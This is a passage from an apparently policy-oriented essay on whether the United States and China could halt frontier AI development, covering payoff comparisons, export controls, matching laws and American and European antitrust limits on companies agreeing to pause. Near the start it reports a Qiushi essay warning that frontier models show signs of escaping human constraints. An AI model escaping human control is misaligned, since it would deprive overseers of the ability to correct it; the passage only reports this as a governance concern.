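Official Chinese warnings about AI grew stronger that autumn. On 3 November, the Chinese news site ifeng reported that the country's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The same month, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt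 Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it harder to argue that nobody senior in Beijing takes the danger seriously, though it is not an offer to stop.

Britain wants to bring more countries in. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue in 2027 as president of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. Burnham's office listed four subjects for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A halt is not among them, but disclosure and independent checks would make a later halt easier to verify.

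### Would China want a freeze?

Amodei calls the chance that China joins a global pause "very low". The AI Futures Project is more hopeful because it thinks China shares many American fears and is losing the race. Alexander points out that a country that is behind gains from an enforced tie.

But a freeze at present levels would preserve the United States' lead. Reagan objected to Gorbachev's 1985 nuclear test halt on similar grounds.

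Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to either country and losing is worth nothing. There is a 10 percent chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which leaves both with nothing. If it doesn't, the United States has a 60 percent chance of winning and China has a 40 percent chance. Racing is then worth 10 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5.4 to the United States and 3.6 to China. The table compares these values with those of three possible agreements.

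| Outcome | Worth to the US | Worth to China |
|---|---|---|
| Race with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Race with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Freeze at present levels | 7 | 3 |
| Equal ceiling, with China catching up fully | 5 | 5 |
| Ceiling that preserves part of the American lead | 6 | 4 |

At a 10 percent risk, China refuses the freeze and the United States refuses the equal ceiling. Each can honestly say that it wants an agreement and that the other is being unreasonable. Both would gain from the compromise in the last row if they could find it. At a 30 percent risk, both countries prefer any of the three agreements to a race, so they have much less reason to argue over terms. If the Qiushi essay reflects what Chinese leaders believe, it may therefore matter more than any proposed terms.

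Each country's interest in a deal also depends on the size of the lead. In the LessWrong discussion *AI 2040 Is It Actually a Deal*, a defender of Plan A concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The United States would then have more reason to want one. In the example, if each country had an even chance of winning and the risk was 10 percent, racing would be worth 4.5 to each. Both would accept an equal ceiling worth 5 but gain little from it.

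The published proposals would do more to even out the two countries' positions than to preserve the American lead. MIRI lists giving up that lead among the drawbacks of its treaty. Plan A would probably erase much of it as well, because Chinese companies would see American algorithms while the shared ceiling kept American companies from moving ahead. In return, Planned Obsolescence's *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice* explains, neither country would need to fear that the other was cutting corners to get ahead. An American president would have to persuade Congress that this was worth it, probably while companies warned that the country was giving away its advantage.

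An agreement that both sides accept at first may also later stop suiting one of them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can help show whether a country broke a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Suppose China accepts the compromise worth 4, then learns enough from American algorithms to have a 60 percent chance of winning a new race. Racing would now be worth 5.4 to China, so it would do better to leave. MIRI's requirement that a departing country give up its chips is meant to prevent this, but China would have to comply with that requirement while leaving.

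Friedman also doubts that any such agreement can be "trustless", as Plan A's supporters hope. Each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. It would also have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying. Spying might worry the United States more, because it has more secrets to lose while it leads. Publishing the algorithms, as Plan A requires, would remove part of this problem.

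### Do export controls help or hurt?

American export controls restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By slowing Chinese AI development, these controls can give American companies time to be careful without any promise from China. Suppose the United States leads by eight months and develops AI at half speed for a year, making six months' progress. If China continues at full speed, the American lead falls to two months. If export controls hold China to three-quarters of its normal speed, the lead falls to five months, and if they hold it to half speed, the lead stays at eight.

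They also give the United States something to trade. MIRI's treaty would allow only members to own large clusters of AI chips, so joining would be a legal way to get them. Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly license chip sales and inspect the factories. A Chinese company could then buy chips that it cannot buy now, if it put them where American auditors could see them.

But a country trying to hold China back will find it harder to convince China that a freeze has a different purpose. Export controls have also created a problem for future inspectors, because owners of smuggled chips have an obvious reason not to declare them. MIRI estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. A cluster of 100,000 could exceed the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. MIRI suggests that governments could pay people to put their chips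 in monitored centres, and an amnesty would probably also help.

Whether a longer lead is worth the lost trust depends on what the United States plans to do with the time. If it expects no agreement, the lead is valuable and the lost trust matters little. If it wants to negotiate soon, it could keep the controls but publish the terms for relaxing them. For example, it might license 5,000 new chips for every 10,000 existing ones that inspectors confirm in a monitored data centre. China would then gain by revealing its chips, and the United States would learn where they were before it gave up much of its advantage.

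### Slowing down without a deal

Amodei thinks a parallel slowdown without a deal is more realistic. In that scenario, China would slow down because of American controls and the Communist Party's fear for its own power. Neither country would have to promise anything, let in the other's inspectors or have its legislature approve a treaty.

A parallel slowdown goes only as far as each country wants to go by itself. If the United States is willing to lose five months of its lead, it will slow down by that much and then speed up again. It also can't tell whether China has slowed down by choice or because it is struggling to get chips, in which case China could speed up again when the shortage ends. The Chinese Communist Party might also try to stay in power by bringing the leading companies under closer control and having them build powerful AI for the state, rather than by slowing down.

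### A treaty or matching laws

The United States and China could begin a joint halt without a treaty. Congress and China's legislature could each pass a law that takes effect when the other country's law does. Each country's halt would then depend on the other's, unlike in a parallel slowdown, but neither government would owe the other a duty under international law.

If the American and Chinese laws each take effect only once the other is in force, neither ever will. Companies that each wait for the others to pause face the same deadlock. Both laws could instead take effect 30 days after the second country enacts its law. If Congress passed its law on 1 March and China passed its law on 10 May, both halts would begin on 9 June. By going first, the United States would risk only some embarrassment if China never passed its law.

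The two laws would also need to define the halt in the same way. A Chinese law that banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations should not trigger an American ban on runs above 10²⁴. Each country would need someone to decide whether the other's law matches its own closely enough, and later whether the other country is obeying it. In the United States this would probably be the president, who could refuse to certify an adequate Chinese law or certify a useless one. Congress could limit that discretion by writing the criteria for certification into the statute, including what inspectors must be able to see.

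Matching laws would be somewhat easier to pass than a treaty. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 senators if all are present, while an ordinary law usually needs 60 in practice, along with a majority in the House and the president's signature. But the laws would be easier to abandon. MIRI's treaty requires a year's notice before withdrawal, whereas a new Congress could repeal a statute in days. American officials might also doubt that a Chinese law would restrain the party that controls the legislature. Each law could require six months' warning before repeal, but either government could repeal that requirement too.

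The same method could begin with something smaller than a halt, such as the waiting period between models that Amodei wants Congress to impose. Congress could require 60 days immediately and 90 days once China had adopted a 90-day wait. American companies would lose some ground during the first 60 days, but the last 30 would apply only if their Chinese rivals were waiting as well. The president would need evidence from inside Chinese companies to confirm that they were waiting, but the channel agreed in September covers only incidents.

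## Would it be lawful for competing companies to agree to halt?

American law lets a company stop developing AI whenever it likes, but it may forbid two competitors from agreeing that both will stop. The law treats these cases differently because customers of a company that halts alone can switch to a competitor whose models are still improving, but they lose that option if both companies halt. No court is known to have decided whether danger to the public would justify such an agreement between AI companies.

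### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it must prove an agreement, so Alder does not breach Section 1 if it stops because it considers its own model dangerous. Nor does Birch if it sees Alder stop and decides on its own to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit cannot proceed just because competitors behaved similarly. The complaint must also allege facts that suggest they agreed.

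Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the companies' justifications. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". An agreement to halt, on its face, limits what the companies develop and sell.

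The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games its members could show on television. The Court did not apply the per se rule to this limit, because a sports league can't exist unless competing teams agree on some things, such as the number of players. But it still found the limit unlawful under the rule of reason.

Losing an antitrust suit over a halt would be expensive. Suppose four companies with a combined 20 million paying subscribers halt for six months, and a jury finds that the halt made each subscription worth $2 a month less. The court would triple the $240 million loss to $720 million, and the subscribers could collect all of it from any one of the four companies. State attorneys general can also sue, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

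### Why safety may not be a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not defend their ban by arguing that it didn't do so in their profession.

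The case is a serious obstacle to an AI halt even under the rule of reason. The companies would want to argue that competition is making AI dangerous, which is close to the engineers' argument. One competition expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition at all. The expert also fears that if courts considered safety, they would go on to consider other social goals.

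### How the risk grows with commitment

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has written the most detailed legal analysis of a joint halt. He developed it in a long paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), and in two articles for the legal site Lawfare. In the March article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he suggests that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but he also counts it among the hard cases for competition law. He examines the four versions of *Coordinated Pausing*, the scheme in which a failed safety test at one company leads the others to pause:

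- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because nobody has agreed to anything.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the test results. But Birch must still stop when Alder's model fails, so it may work like an agreement between the two.
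- If the companies sign a contract with one another, there is a considerable risk that a court will treat it as illegal per se.
- If a law requires the pause, the companies do not break competition law by obeying it.

The features that make a halt credible also help to prove that the companies agreed. In his June article, Felstead lists commitment, duties to notify, verification and consequences for cheating. The five-company contract described earlier has all four. Someone suing Alder would hardly need to look for evidence, because the contract names the parties, lists the work that stops and sets the penalties, and the law firm's notice gives the date it took effect. Keeping the signatures secret until enough companies had signed would probably make a judge more suspicious.

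American courts also generally refuse to enforce an agreement that the Sherman Act forbids. If Birch secretly resumed training and the others sued for the agreed penalty, Birch could argue that the contract was illegal from the start. If the court agreed, the companies would have risked antitrust liability for a contract they could not enforce.

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, a few words may make the difference between a unilateral promise and an agreement. Felstead thinks a bare promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival might count as OpenAI's own decision. But OpenAI also promised to start assisting the rival, which would presumably require the rival's consent. If the two companies worked out the details, they might be making an illegal agreement to limit output.

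### Why a court might allow it

The companies could make two arguments against applying the per se rule. The first is that courts have little experience with halts triggered by a dangerous AI model, and the Supreme Court recognised in the NCAA case that courts may decline to apply the rule to arrangements they have little experience with. The second is that some cooperation is necessary for the companies to have a safe product to sell at all.

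They would then have to distinguish the engineers' case. A client who wanted a safe bridge could pay a careful engineer more, so competition could reward safety. But a customer who buys a safe AI model from Alder is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by Birch's model. Felstead argued in June that the risks are catastrophic and that most of the people who bear them are neither buyers nor sellers. He thinks a court might therefore look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by test results.

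This argument is reasonable, but the companies would need to win both parts of it. If their lawyers saw a 60 percent chance of avoiding the per se rule and then a 40 percent chance of winning on safety, the agreement would have a 24 percent chance of surviving. Even a company that expected to win might prefer not to spend years in court.

Much safety work short of a halt carries less legal risk. Felstead expects courts to uphold most joint testing and sharing of incident reports. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A professional code would be a poor way to organise a halt because, according to LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a profession's rules can get the more lenient review only if, among other things,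 they do not directly affect prices or output.

### Safety as a cover for collusion

Leading AI companies could gain from a joint halt even if their models were harmless. Suppose Alder spends $10 billion a year developing better models. A six-month halt would save it up to $5 billion while its customers kept paying for existing ones. If Alder's main rivals had stopped too, it would have less reason to cut prices. If the halt also bound smaller companies, they could not catch up.

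That possibility explains much of the hostility to Amodei's September request for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between companies. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. Speaking for himself, Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an exemption at the same time, since the two together could protect them from challengers. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline. Hanley and Rao (2026) also criticize the request in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, which the Washington Monthly published under a summary calling the request "a ruse".

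Companies could design a genuine safety agreement to look different from a cartel. An outsider would decide when the danger was great enough to trigger the halt, the halt would have an end date, and the companies would publish the terms and never discuss prices. They could also promise to spend any savings from the halt on safety research. These features would not make the agreement legal, but a company that refused them would give judges and regulators good reason to doubt its motives.

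### Could separate promises count as an agreement?

Companies that make their promises separately and in public could still be accused of making an illegal agreement. Subscribers have already made a similar claim. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they treat Amodei's essay of 12 September, and the public replies of Altman, Musk and Hassabis that day, as an illegal agreement to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

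On those facts the case looks weak. The replies contained no date, amount or condition, and three executives who agree that slowing down is a good idea have not clearly agreed to do it. Amodei also asked the government to mediate or at least permit the talks, which suggests he thought they had yet to reach a real agreement. But the subscribers may find private messages that add to the public ones, and the case would be stronger if all four companies had then slowed down in the same way.

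More precise promises would carry more risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to restrict how cheaper cinemas showed its films. The letter named all eight recipients, so each knew the others had received the same request. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could form a conspiracy by going along with the plan, even if they had never discussed it with one another. If Alder publicly promises to halt once Birch and Cedar do, and both then halt in reply, a court could see Alder's promise as similar to that letter.

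Alder might face legal trouble even if no rival replied. The FTC can act against "unfair methods of competition" under a separate law, and it has used this power against invitations to collude that no rival accepted. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, which published newspaper coupon inserts. The company's chief executive had told analysts on a public call that Valassis would raise its prices and leave its main rival's customers alone, but would return to a price war if the rival pursued Valassis's customers. This promise was public and conditional, but it concerned prices and customers rather than safety. Because the case settled, no court ruled on it.

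Anthropic's June statement that "we expect that we would" pause if others verifiably did is much vaguer than this, and it appears in an essay about public policy. The earlier advice for making such a promise credible was to name the rivals, list the work that would stop and appoint someone to decide when the condition was met. Each of these steps would make the promise look more like an offer. A danger-only promise carries far less legal risk, because Alder can keep it without knowing what Birch does.

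### European law

European Union law also forbids agreements between companies to limit production or technical development. Unlike American law, it sets out a general exception in its main treaty provision. An agreement may be lawful if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Companies could argue that preventing a catastrophe benefits consumers, but they would have difficulty showing that a halt by every leading developer leaves substantial competition in place.

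A narrower EU regulation protects some joint research. Its reasoning, quoted in Felstead's 2025 paper, lists "a quicker launch" of new products among the benefits that consumers can expect, whereas a halt would delay new products. The regulation also generally covers competitors only if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent, and several frontier companies acting together would probably exceed that.

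### Guidance, an exemption or an order

In 2000, the agencies published guidelines for American companies on working with competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies presumed lawful, such as research projects that left at least three other independent efforts able to replace them. An agreement among four of the five imaginary companies would not have qualified, because only Elm would remain as an independent effort. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner but not yet its chairman, voted against withdrawing them.

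On 23 February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors (*DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). They later extended the comment deadline to 21 May. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed industry-specific exceptions. In mid-November, most experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted still wanted guidance and opposed a formal exemption.

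Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states how it would respond to a specific proposal. That would be quicker than waiting for general guidelines, and the companies would have to disclose their plan before carrying it out. But neither letters nor guidelines bind the subscribers or states that might sue. Informal approval from the White House would not protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape liability for fixing prices by showing that officials had known of their scheme and tacitly approved it.

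| Way out | What it would do for a joint halt | Who could still sue |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Explain when the agencies would object | States and private parties, or the agencies after a change of policy |
| Business review letter | Give the Justice Department's view of one plan | States and private parties |
| Broader protection for joint research | Replace the per se rule with the rule of reason, and end triple damages | Anyone who could before, but with a harder case |
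| Exemption | Make a halt on stated terms lawful | Nobody under federal competition law, if the companies kept to the terms |
| Law ordering a halt | Remove the need for an agreement | Nobody under competition law, for obeying it |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some joint research the protection in the third row, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would amend the act to allow pauses that companies can show are linked to reducing a risk, if the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. The amendment would also have to require courts to count greater safety as a benefit. Otherwise, a halt might escape the per se rule but still be unlawful for the same reason as the engineers' ban.

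An exemption could cover only the exchange of information. Congress passed one like this for cybersecurity threats in 2015, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for the risks of frontier models. If Congress passed that bill, Alder could warn Birch about a failed test without much legal worry, but an agreement to stop training probably would not count as exchanging "information or assistance". A full exemption for halts would solve that problem, but it has little political support. Senator Josh Hawley told a recent hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt the most powerful companies in history.

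Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that orders the halt, though in June he saw no sign that one was coming. Congress could require every frontier developer to stop when a model crossed a stated danger threshold. Each developer would then be obeying the law rather than an agreement with its rivals. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, also wants Congress to legislate instead of letting the companies police themselves, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

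Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition between them, and the subscribers who sued in September say they don't object to such lobbying. Alder and Birch could therefore jointly ask Congress to order both of them to halt. Until Congress acted, each would still have to decide independently whether to keep training.
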